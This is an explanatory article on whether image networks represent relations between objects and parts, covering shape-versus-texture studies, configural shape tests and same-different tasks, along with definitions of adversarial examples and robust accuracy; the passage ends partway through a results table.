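# The limits of deep learning in judging relations between objects and resisting adversarial images

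## What image networks compute, and what counts as a relation or an attack

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs mostly match the answers people supplied. From 2012 on, these networks displaced other methods of recognizing objects in photographs. For most of the time since, critics have argued that the networks identify objects without representing how those objects relate to one another, and that a tiny, deliberate change to a picture can make the networks misidentify what it shows.

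Both criticisms concern how a network gets from pixels to an answer. A photograph of a cup on a table, to the left of a bowl, can illustrate the process.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network applies the same small blocks of weights, called filters, at every position in a picture. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath and sums the products. The sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks that later researchers used as a standard of comparison. The first layer of a ResNet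 slides 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over the photograph in steps of two pixels. This produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 positions, each showing where one pattern occurs. Later layers apply their filters to these maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to larger combinations, such as a curved rim next to a handle. The grid shrinks to 56 by 56, then 28, 14 and finally 7, while in the 34-layer version the number of maps grows from 64 to 512.

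The photograph is now a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each of its 49 positions. The cup mostly affects the numbers on the left of the grid, and the bowl mostly those on the right. The network then averages each of the 512 maps over the 49 positions, which discards the grid and leaves 512 numbers for the whole image. This step, called pooling, merges the features of all image patches into one embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents an image or a text. A last layer turns the 512 numbers into 1,000 class scores, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million labelled training photographs. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the network outputs the most probable category, perhaps "cup". This method works very well for naming objects. The best combination of ResNets that He and colleagues tried left the right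 category out of its five most probable categories for only 3.57% of the test images.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sliding filters with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 768 numbers. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector. It then adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers for each position, because the later layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. It also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch.

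The vectors then pass through the attention layers, of which the smallest version has 12. Each layer computes a weight for every pair of vectors from their contents, and each vector receives a weighted sum of information from the others. A patch showing the cup can therefore receive information from a patch showing the bowl in the first layer. In a convolutional network, information from two distant objects can be combined only after several layers have widened the area that each position covers. After the attention step in each layer, a small two-layer network processes each vector separately. At the end, a classifier computes the scores from the class token alone, so that vector has to contain everything the answer depends on. The class token serves the same purpose as averaging in a ResNet.

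A convolutional network has the idea of neighbourhood built into every layer, but a vision transformer has hardly any of it. When training starts, the transformer's position embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that "all spatial relations between the patches have to be learned from scratch". They mean where the patches lie, which is a simpler matter than how objects relate. Learning this layout takes more training data. Trained on ImageNet alone, their models scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After training on 14 million images first, one of their models reached 85.30% accuracy on ImageNet, still behind the best convolutional networks of the day. With about 300 million images, their largest model reached 88.55%, roughly level with the best convolutional networks.

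### What text adds

A contrastive image-text model consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP doesn't need a fixed list of categories to classify a photograph. A user writes candidate captions, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

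A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text, so a user can ask where the cup is in a photo. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small network connects a vision encoder to a language model. This network compresses each 2 by 2 block of visual features into one token, the unit of input for a language model.

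A classifier or CLIP pools the photograph into one embedding, whereas a vision-language model typically receives hundreds of vectors that still correspond to places in the image, which matters for judging relations. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages these in blocks of 16 to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. This grid is coarser, but it still has the cup and the bowl on separate sides.

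Some recent models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that multiplies each block of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix, adds the block's coordinates and passes the result straight to the language model. Recognition then happens inside the language model. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) averaged this model's image vectors at each layer and trained a linear classifier to identify which of 31 concepts the image showed. The classifier was right 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% of the time at layer 21. The experiment did not test what these layers encode about how objects are arranged.

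### What a relation is

In *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations*, Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017) describe a scene as a set of objects and the relations among them. A relation is a fact about two or more objects that nobody could learn by examining only one of them. "Is left of" is a relation because it depends on two objects and their order, while "is white" is a property because we can check it by looking at a single object, such as a cup.

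Now swap the cup and the bowl and take the photograph again:

| | Objects | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph | cup, bowl | cup left of bowl |
| Second photograph | cup, bowl | bowl left of cup |

Suppose one photograph shows a cup to the left of a bowl, and another shows the same cup to the right of the same bowl. A system that stores only a list of the objects cannot tell the photographs apart. The cup's position in the frame doesn't determine the relation either, because the cup would still be left of the bowl if both were moved to the right-hand edge of the table. Sameness is also a relation, so a single curve on a page can't be "same" or "different" without another curve to compare it with.

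Averaging could leave a network with only the list. Suppose one of the 512 maps in the ResNet has the value 1 at the cup's position and 0 at the other 48, and another map does the same for the bowl. Pooling reduces each map to 1/49, whether or not the cup and bowl have been swapped. Information about arrangement can still survive pooling if an earlier layer has computed something that depends on both objects at once, such as a map that is high only where a cup has a bowl to its right. The architecture allows such a map, but whether a network learns one depends on training.

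A label such as "cup" does not require a network to encode where the cup is relative to the bowl. During training, the penalty for the photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to "cup", so two networks with the same p get the same penalty even if only one encodes the arrangement. Common training practice also changes the arrangement while keeping the label. Kaiming He and colleagues resized each picture so that its shorter side measured between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut a random 224 by 224 piece out of either the picture or its mirror image. In the mirror image the cup is to the right of the bowl, but the correct label is still "cup". At the largest setting the piece covers only about a fifth of a square picture, so the bowl may be missing entirely. This training does not reward the network for distinguishing left from right, although a network can still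 encode information that its labels don't require.

### What an adversarial example is

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Its formal meaning is short. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and f_c(x) the score that the network gives to class c; the prediction is the class with the highest score. Someone adds a change d to the pixel values. The altered image x + d is an adversarial example if

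- the class with the highest score f_c(x + d) is not y, and
- ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. The definition usually comes with a condition that the budget should be small enough for y to remain the true answer for every permitted image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) state this condition in *RobustBench*, which set up a public ranking of networks built to withstand such changes. Without it, repainting the cup as a bowl would count as an attack, even though the true answer would have changed.

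Researchers most often use the maximum norm, written L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Every value may change at once, each in its own direction, which allows 150,528 separate adjustments in the photograph of the cup. For their ranking, Croce and colleagues chose 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

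Among the other norms, L0 counts how many values changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is straight-line distance. A budget in one norm does not carry over to another. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 uses exactly the full L-infinity budget but has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 in the same ranking. This is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that anyone testing a defence must stay within the norm and size its designers stated. An attack that succeeds outside those limits is worth knowing about, but it does not refute the designers' claim.

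Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with 17 possible settings for each, the number of variants has 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run attacks, which are procedures that search for a harmful change, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

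Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may miss harmful changes that exist. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 unaltered images right, and one attack finds a harmful change for 30 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is then 60%. If a stronger attack finds harmful changes for another 8, the figure drops to 52%, which is a tighter bound. The true value may be lower still. Other methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the accuracy measured with attacks.

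A robust accuracy figure also means little without its perturbation budget, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting robust accuracy as a curve against ε, because the ranking of networks can change with the budget. In their tests on CIFAR-10, varying the L2 budget moved 17 defences by five or more places in the ranking.

### The claims at issue

*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) gives a well-known illustration of the claim that networks miss relations. One convolutional network had correctly labelled a complicated photograph as a flute, but a convolutional network given plain drawings of two curves failed to learn whether the curves were the same, even after millions of training examples. Models of late 2026 pass many relational tests that earlier ones failed, so anyone making the claim today has to say which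 models and which relations it covers.

The claim that altered images fool networks is as old as the term "adversarial example". Modern versions of the claim differ in how small a change is enough, which network it fools, and how many resources the attacker needs.

A further claim joins the two by treating errors on altered images as evidence that networks lack relations, or lack any structured representation of a scene. Its supporters usually state it more broadly. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) takes the sensitivity of networks to such images as grounds for doubting that they learn high-level abstractions. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes from the same errors that networks "simply don't perceive things the way we do". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) quotes an early worry of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy,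 who studied these images, that training builds only "a Potemkin village". An argument about the parts of objects connects these broader doubts to relations. The argument is that if a network represented a cup as a hollow body with a handle attached to its side, changing each pixel slightly should not make the network classify the cup as something else, because the handle is still attached to the body. On this view, every successful attack is a symptom of missing relations, and a network that represented them ought to be harder to attack.

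## Recognising objects from local texture and parts

Researchers can test whether a network represents a cup as a hollow body with a handle on its side without attacking the network, but a photograph of a cup also contains simpler clues to the label. The glaze has a texture, a pattern that stays statistically the same across a region. The outline has local shape, which is the curvature of an edge or the angle between two edges at one place, such as the bend where the handle meets the body. The parts also have an arrangement, with the handle on the side of the body and not underneath it, which psychologists call configural shape. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials* (Samet, 2025) explains that people can often perceive local shape independently of the whole object, whereas configural shape is the position of the parts relative to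 one another. Of these clues, only the arrangement is a relation, here between the parts of one cup rather than between a separate cup and bowl.

In ordinary photographs, texture, local shape and arrangement occur together. A picture of a zebra has stripes, hooves, and legs beneath a body, so a network that scores well on zebras could be relying on any of these. Experimenters have therefore built networks that cannot use arrangement, and images in which the three cues conflict.

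### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the arrangement of large parts. They took a 50-layer ResNet and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. As a result, each position in the final grid depends on an image patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on the version. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, turns those into a score for every class, and averages the scores over all patches, which discards the patches' positions as pooling does. The name BagNet alludes to the bag of words, an older way of classifying texts that counts the words in a document and ignores their order.

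Each patch BagNet-33 uses is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, yet its five most probable categories included the right one for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, level with AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the turn to deep learning in object recognition. The highest-scoring patches help explain these results. Those for the tench, a large fish, show fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Such clues can also mislead, as when the apple-like edges of cucumber pieces in a picture of a cleaver led to the label "Granny Smith".

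BagNets show that a network can label most ImageNet images correctly without using the arrangement of features, but they do not show that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network without the same restriction. They rebuilt photographs with an algorithm that scatters local features across the picture while roughly preserving their statistics. People had great difficulty recognising many of the resulting images, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

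In another comparison, they replaced patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. Let L(x) be the score for a class, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be changes to well-separated parts of image x. For a BagNet, the losses add up exactly:

L(x) − L(x + d₁ + d₂ + …) = [L(x) − L(x + d₁)] + [L(x) − L(x + d₂)] + …

Five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The equation nearly held for VGG-16 when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. It held less well for deeper and more accurate networks, and the scattering algorithm did not work for ResNets. So in 2019, the evidence that ordinary networks behave like BagNets was strongest for VGG-16, an older design.

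BagNets also don't separate texture from local shape, because a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak as well as fur.

### Setting shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) produced 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. People viewed each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, under instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

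The usual measure is shape preference (or shape bias), the fraction of answers matching the shape among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape preference = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. The networks did so in 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's most probable label was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

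Convolutional networks can learn to favour shape over texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by changing only the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape preference was 81%, so the original network's low figure came from its training images, not its architecture.

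The repainted images were much harder for BagNets. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNet-9 on them, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. The unrestricted ResNet-50 dropped only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that repainting forces a network to combine information across long distances. The results don't fully support this, because BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% with 1,000 categories to choose from, and patches somewhat larger than 33 pixels might close much of the remaining gap to ResNet-50. A cat with elephant skin also keeps its pointed ears, so a network could recognise it from local shape alone.

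### Outlines, silhouettes and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, investigated which aspects of shape the networks use. They first filled 40 silhouettes, each with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, gave the shape's label as its first answer for 5 pictures and the texture's label for 4. A shape preference score would leave out the other 31, for which it gave neither label. VGG-19 assigned the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 artefacts but only 3 of 20 animals.

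They then tested pictures with little or none of the usual texture. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. The silhouette count fell to 9 when the shapes were red and to 7 when they were white on black. People recognize such silhouettes easily, so 20 of 40 is poor by human standards, but a network that used no shape information would have got fewer right. The result fits with *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, in which Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to shape.

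Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were using local shape. A silhouette of a bear with mostly straight edges had produced the answers "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", all of which have straight edges. To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and altered each in two ways.

| Alteration | VGG-19: right label in top five | People: correct after a one-second view |
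|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged, edges mostly intact | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Parts in place, edges made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% |

This experiment separates local shape from arrangement, and VGG-19 and the human participants gave opposite results. But it used only six pictures, and its top-five criterion was lenient. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged silhouettes as curly-haired dogs, so the edges may also have acted as a misleading texture. Rearranging the parts had some effect, since the right label was on average 2.26 times more probable for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones.

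Later work by the same group found a similar pattern with simpler figures. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes how networks trained to tell squares from circles consistently labelled a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curves.

### Changing only the arrangement

Rearranging parts usually damages some of the edges, so the next tests tried to keep the edges intact. York University (2022) announced a study by Nicholas Baker and James Elder that used silhouettes called "Frankensteins". According to Samet, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette across the middle, turned one half around and reattached it. The outline stayed continuous and just as complex, but the halves no longer fitted together as they do in the real animal or object. People were much worse at recognising the altered silhouettes. Elder concluded that deep convolutional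 networks lack the configural shape perception that people use. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues found that networks' internal representations lacked the human sensitivity to changes in how parts relate.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* gives an example of how a network can use local shape instead of judging a relation. The experimenters trained networks on pictures of two polygons, one of which contained a red dot, to judge whether the polygon with the dot had more sides than the other. ResNet-50 scored 100% on triangles, squares and pentagons, but only 50%, chance level, on polygons with six, eight and ten sides. Most of the human participants applied the rule to these new polygons without difficulty. The networks may have relied on corner angles. In the training pictures,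 a dot near a 60-degree corner always meant "fewer" and a dot near a 108-degree corner always meant "more", and a few extra rules covered the squares. A network could therefore get every training picture right without comparing the numbers of sides.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test using pairs of pictures that differ only in how their pieces are arranged. Each pair is made from 16 square pieces, painted by an image generator, that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The two pictures therefore have the same texture and the same local shapes within each piece. The test has 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs for which it labels both pictures correctly.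 Random guessing would score about 1.2%, or 1 in 81.

The tests differ in which information they leave in the picture:

| Test | Texture | Local shape | Arrangement of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNets | usable | usable | unusable beyond one patch |
| Cat with elephant skin | elephant | cat | cat |
| Rearranged silhouettes | absent | mostly intact | destroyed |
| Jagged silhouettes | absent apart from the jagged edge | destroyed | intact |
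| Anagrams | same in both pictures | same in both pictures | different |

New edges appear where two pieces of an anagram meet, and a network might identify the animal from those seams. BagNets can test this because their patches can straddle a seam but cannot cover the whole animal. The three BagNet versions solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, so the seams alone reveal very little about the animal.

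Doshi and colleagues tested 86 image networks and found very large differences:

| Network | How it was trained | Pairs solved (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 56 |

The best networks came close to human scores, so it is no longer true that image networks in general ignore how parts are arranged. The results match the older experiments for ResNet-50 but not for DINOv2 or SigLIP.

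### Has sensitivity to arrangement risen with shape preference?

Shape preference and the configural shape score were only loosely related across the 86 networks. Their correlation was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The link almost disappears when researchers raise shape preference on purpose. Doshi and colleagues looked at networks trained on repainted images, networks trained on attacked versions of their training images (adversarial training), and networks that pass on only their strongest activations. All of these methods raised shape preference considerably but raised the configural shape score little or not at all.

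Part of the reason is that shape preference counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network answers 30 of 100 conflict pictures by shape and 10 by texture, and gets the other 60 wrong. Its shape preference is 75%. If new training cuts the texture answers to 2 and leaves the shape answers at 30, the preference rises to 94%, although the network recognizes no more shapes than before. Doshi and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with real networks. In the standard conflict pictures, the misleading texture also fills the background. Removing it from the background raised shape preference substantially across the 86 networks, and for ordinary networks the increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted images.

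*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows conflict pictures in which outlines from the texture image are still visible, so an answer counted as "texture" may rest on shape. The original set was open to the same problem because Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture".

With those reservations, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders mostly followed texture on conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and that guiding the training with language moved them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on how human vision develops also produced a shift towards shape. Both rely on conflict pictures, so neither shows that the networks became more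 sensitive to arrangement.

Other recent work finds that networks encode more shape information than their texture bias suggests. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal features of 25 vision transformers separate an object from its background. Many stayed accurate on texturized images, which require shape cues. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on shapes in familiar views. The network then scored 95% on shapes with three-dimensional detail and 84% on flat ones, while people scored 92% and 87%. The earlier layers must already have encoded a good deal about shape, though the scores alone don't show how much of that concerned the arrangement of parts.

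ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to a network's configural shape score. The SigLIP network and the label-trained ViT-B/16 share the ViT-B/16 design and have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), yet one solved 56 pairs and the other 17. The difference must come largely from training. Because the networks were trained on different images and with different kinds of supervision, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

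Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 solves the anagrams. The network divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and they limited which patches could exchange information in a given layer. The score dropped sharply, most of all in the middle layers, when each patch could receive information only from patches up to one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when only patches farther away were allowed. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

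Comparing embeddings gives a similar result for other networks. At every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar embeddings than two wolves made from different pieces. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, an image network trained with text. In its later layers, the two wolves had the more similar embeddings, and by the last layer, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar the embeddings of two pictures were.

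The test is limited to generated paintings of nine kinds of animal. It concerns whole objects, so it does not measure whether a network represents the individual parts and how they combine. It also tests image networks, and a vision-language model of late 2026 may make better or worse use of its image encoder's output. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, May 2026) still described current networks as often relying heavily on local texture.

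Networks can readily learn to use the arrangement of features when training requires it. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, trained networks to identify composite letter figures either from local features or from their arrangement. The networks trained on arrangement performed well on rotated and resized figures, and on features they had never encountered. When both kinds of information were available, networks relied mainly on arrangement.

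## Judging whether two objects are the same

Silhouettes and anagrams test how the parts of one object fit together, whereas sameness is a relation between two separate objects. A network has few shortcuts for judging it. No particular texture or corner angle indicates the answer, since two triangles can be the same and so can two circles. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, said in Quanta Magazine (2021) that whether two objects are the same is the simplest question about a picture whose answer does not depend on which features the picture contains.

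Some animals need very little training to recognise that two objects are the same. Newborn ducklings have learned to do so from a single example. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, contrasted the ducklings with convolutional networks, which sometimes failed after a million examples. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, which compares the flute with the two curves, is a shorter report of the same work.

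### Twenty-three problems with curves

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011, has 23 problems. In each, the learner sorts drawings of closed black curves into two classes and has to work out the rule from labelled examples. A drawing belongs to the first class in problem 1 if its two curves are identical apart from their position, and in problem 9 if the largest of its three curves lies between the other two.

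Kim and colleagues trained each of nine convolutional networks on a million drawings per problem. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. The team kept the best result for each problem and grouped the problems by whether their published descriptions contain words such as "same" or "identical", or phrases such as "left of" or "touching".

The networks did consistently worse on the sameness problems than on the spatial ones. They learned many of the spatial problems well, and network size made little difference there. On sameness problems 7 and 20, even the best network stayed close to chance. Problem 20 requires judging whether one shape is the mirror image of the other across a line midway between them. Fleuret's human participants worked out that rule from about six examples on average.

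The review *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* notes that the human results show no clear gap between the two groups of problems, so sameness may not be harder for every learner. People may still process the two groups differently. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* confirmed the gap for convolutional networks and found that electrical signals from people's brains also differed between the two kinds of task. The paper interprets this difference to mean that sameness draws on working memory and attention.

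### Why stored templates run out

The SVRT problems differ in their drawings as well as their rules, so a problem may be hard because of how its curves look. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second test that uses the same pictures for questions about position and questions about sameness. A generator places two small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. One set of labels records whether the patterns are side by side or one above the other, and another records whether they are identical. In the basic version, each pattern is 4 by 4 pixels and the picture is 60 by 60.

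Some counting shows why a network can't succeed by memorising pictures. Each of a pattern's 16 pixels has two possible values, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 forms. The pattern's top-left corner can be at any of 57 × 57 = 3,249 positions. Two patterns with at least one pixel between them can occupy about 5.16 million pairs of positions, so the number of possible "same" pictures is

65,536 × 5.16 million ≈ 338 billion

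A training run used 20 million pictures, about half of them "same", so the training covered roughly one in 34,000 of the possible "same" pictures.

Kim and colleagues suggested that the networks learned more compact filters called subtraction templates, which have positive weights over one region and matching negative weights over another. If the two regions contain identical patterns, the weighted values cancel and sum to zero. Different patterns can also produce zero by accident, but a few filters with different weights can rule that out. Such a set of filters works for all 65,536 forms, but only for one displacement, such as 20 pixels to the right and 5 down, and a 60 by 60 picture allows 6,344 displacements.

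This explanation predicts that larger patterns should do no harm, even though they have vastly more forms, while larger pictures should make learning harder. The experiments agree:

| Change | Forms of one pattern | Possible displacements | Effect on learning sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from 3 to 7 pixels wide | 512 → 563 trillion | 6,588 → 5,612 | none visible |
| Picture from 30 to 180 pixels wide | 65,536 throughout | 1,364 → 62,264 | lower accuracy, more failed runs |

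When the labels concerned direction, every training run quickly approached 100% accuracy, whatever the size of the picture. With sameness labels, accuracy either jumped suddenly or stayed at 50%, which is chance. In pictures more than 60 pixels wide, over half of these runs stayed at chance. Networks with twice as many layers reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

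The templates remain a hypothesis, since Kim and colleagues inferred them from these learning curves. The hypothesis fits less well with the finding that adding more patterns to a picture also lowered the final accuracy somewhat, because a template for one displacement should work however many patterns there are.

The task became easy when the experimenters separated the two objects. They split each picture into two, each showing one object in its original place, and passed these through two copies of the same convolutional network, which fed their outputs to a classifier. This design, called a Siamese network, learned sameness within 5 million examples at every picture size. No filter had to span both objects, so each copy could discard its object's position and keep only the form. But a relation network, which compares all pairs of grid positions without first separating the objects, had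 the same trouble as an ordinary convolutional network.

The network could therefore compare two objects once it no longer had to determine where one ended and the other began. In this experiment, people separated the objects by hand. Kim and colleagues proposed that brains separate objects through feedback, such as attention. Their networks lacked feedback because information passed through the layers only once.

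### Depth, pretraining and unfamiliar pictures

Other researchers cited these results to support the broader claim that networks without feedback cannot learn sameness at all. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues disputed that claim. They repeated the SVRT experiments with ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and no feedback, and it learned the sameness problems. In *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (2021), Messina, Amato and colleagues had similar success with several recent designs, while the older AlexNet and VGG still struggled. Their best networks exceeded 95% accuracy on four sameness problems, including problem 20, after training on 400,000 drawings.

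Besides being deeper than the earlier networks, the successful ones had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, a stage known as pretraining. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 6,400 pictures of similar curves, and its accuracy stayed at chance. Fifty layers were therefore not enough without pretraining, at least with so few pictures.

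Success on the original drawings is also weak evidence of how a network solved them. The review of visual relational concepts describes a method that needed only 20 training drawings for many of the sameness problems. The method first applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves. A shape that occurs twice leaves regular peaks in the result, so the transform had already done most of the matching.

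A network that has learned sameness itself should also recognise it in new kinds of drawing. In *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, Puebla and Bowers (2021) checked this by training ResNet-50 on 28,000 drawings from problem 1 and then testing it on nine out-of-distribution sets that followed the same rule. Some sets used polygons instead of curves, while others changed the line width or colour, filled in the shapes or replaced them with arrows.

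They measured performance by the probability that the network gives a random "same" drawing a higher score than a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version of the network exceeded 0.9 on new drawings of the original kind and 0.8 on polygons. Drawing the polygons with lines two pixels wide instead of one lowered its performance below 0.8. With randomly coloured lines or arrows, its performance was 0.7 or less. Across the versions, performance "could drop to chance levels".

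More varied training helped only partly. Puebla and Bowers trained the network on all the sets but one and tested it on the one they had left out. They also taught it to judge whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, using drawings from every set. It learned left and right perfectly for all of them. Its sameness scores rose above 0.9 on every set except arrows and objects made of two separate lines. In a longer study, *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Puebla and Bowers found the same general pattern in ResNets with 18 to 152 layers.

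They concluded that the networks had not learned the abstract relation. The result for coloured lines supports this well, because line colour has no bearing on whether two shapes match. The arrows are weaker evidence, because a network that had learned to compare shapes only roughly would also fail on them. "Different" shapes in the original drawings differ along their whole outline, whereas "different" arrows differ only in which way their heads point.

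In 2025, researchers still disagreed about whether convolutional networks can learn the same-different relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argues that they can through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties* (2025), Kellman, Baker and colleagues maintained that much research points to the opposite conclusion for networks trained to classify images. Their evidence includes *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, which trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pairs of new outlines. Kellman and colleagues used a twin network built from copies of AlexNet, similar to the Siamese design of 2018, reasoning that its architecture is built to make comparisons.

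### Pretrained models that generalise

The clearest exception to the failures on unfamiliar pictures was a vision transformer tested by Tartaglini and colleagues. They prepared four sets of pictures, each picture showing two objects on a white background: thick curves like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects. They trained each model on one set and tested it on all four, always with objects it had not seen in training.

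The best model was the image network of a CLIP model. Its accuracy depended heavily on which set it had trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on curves | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
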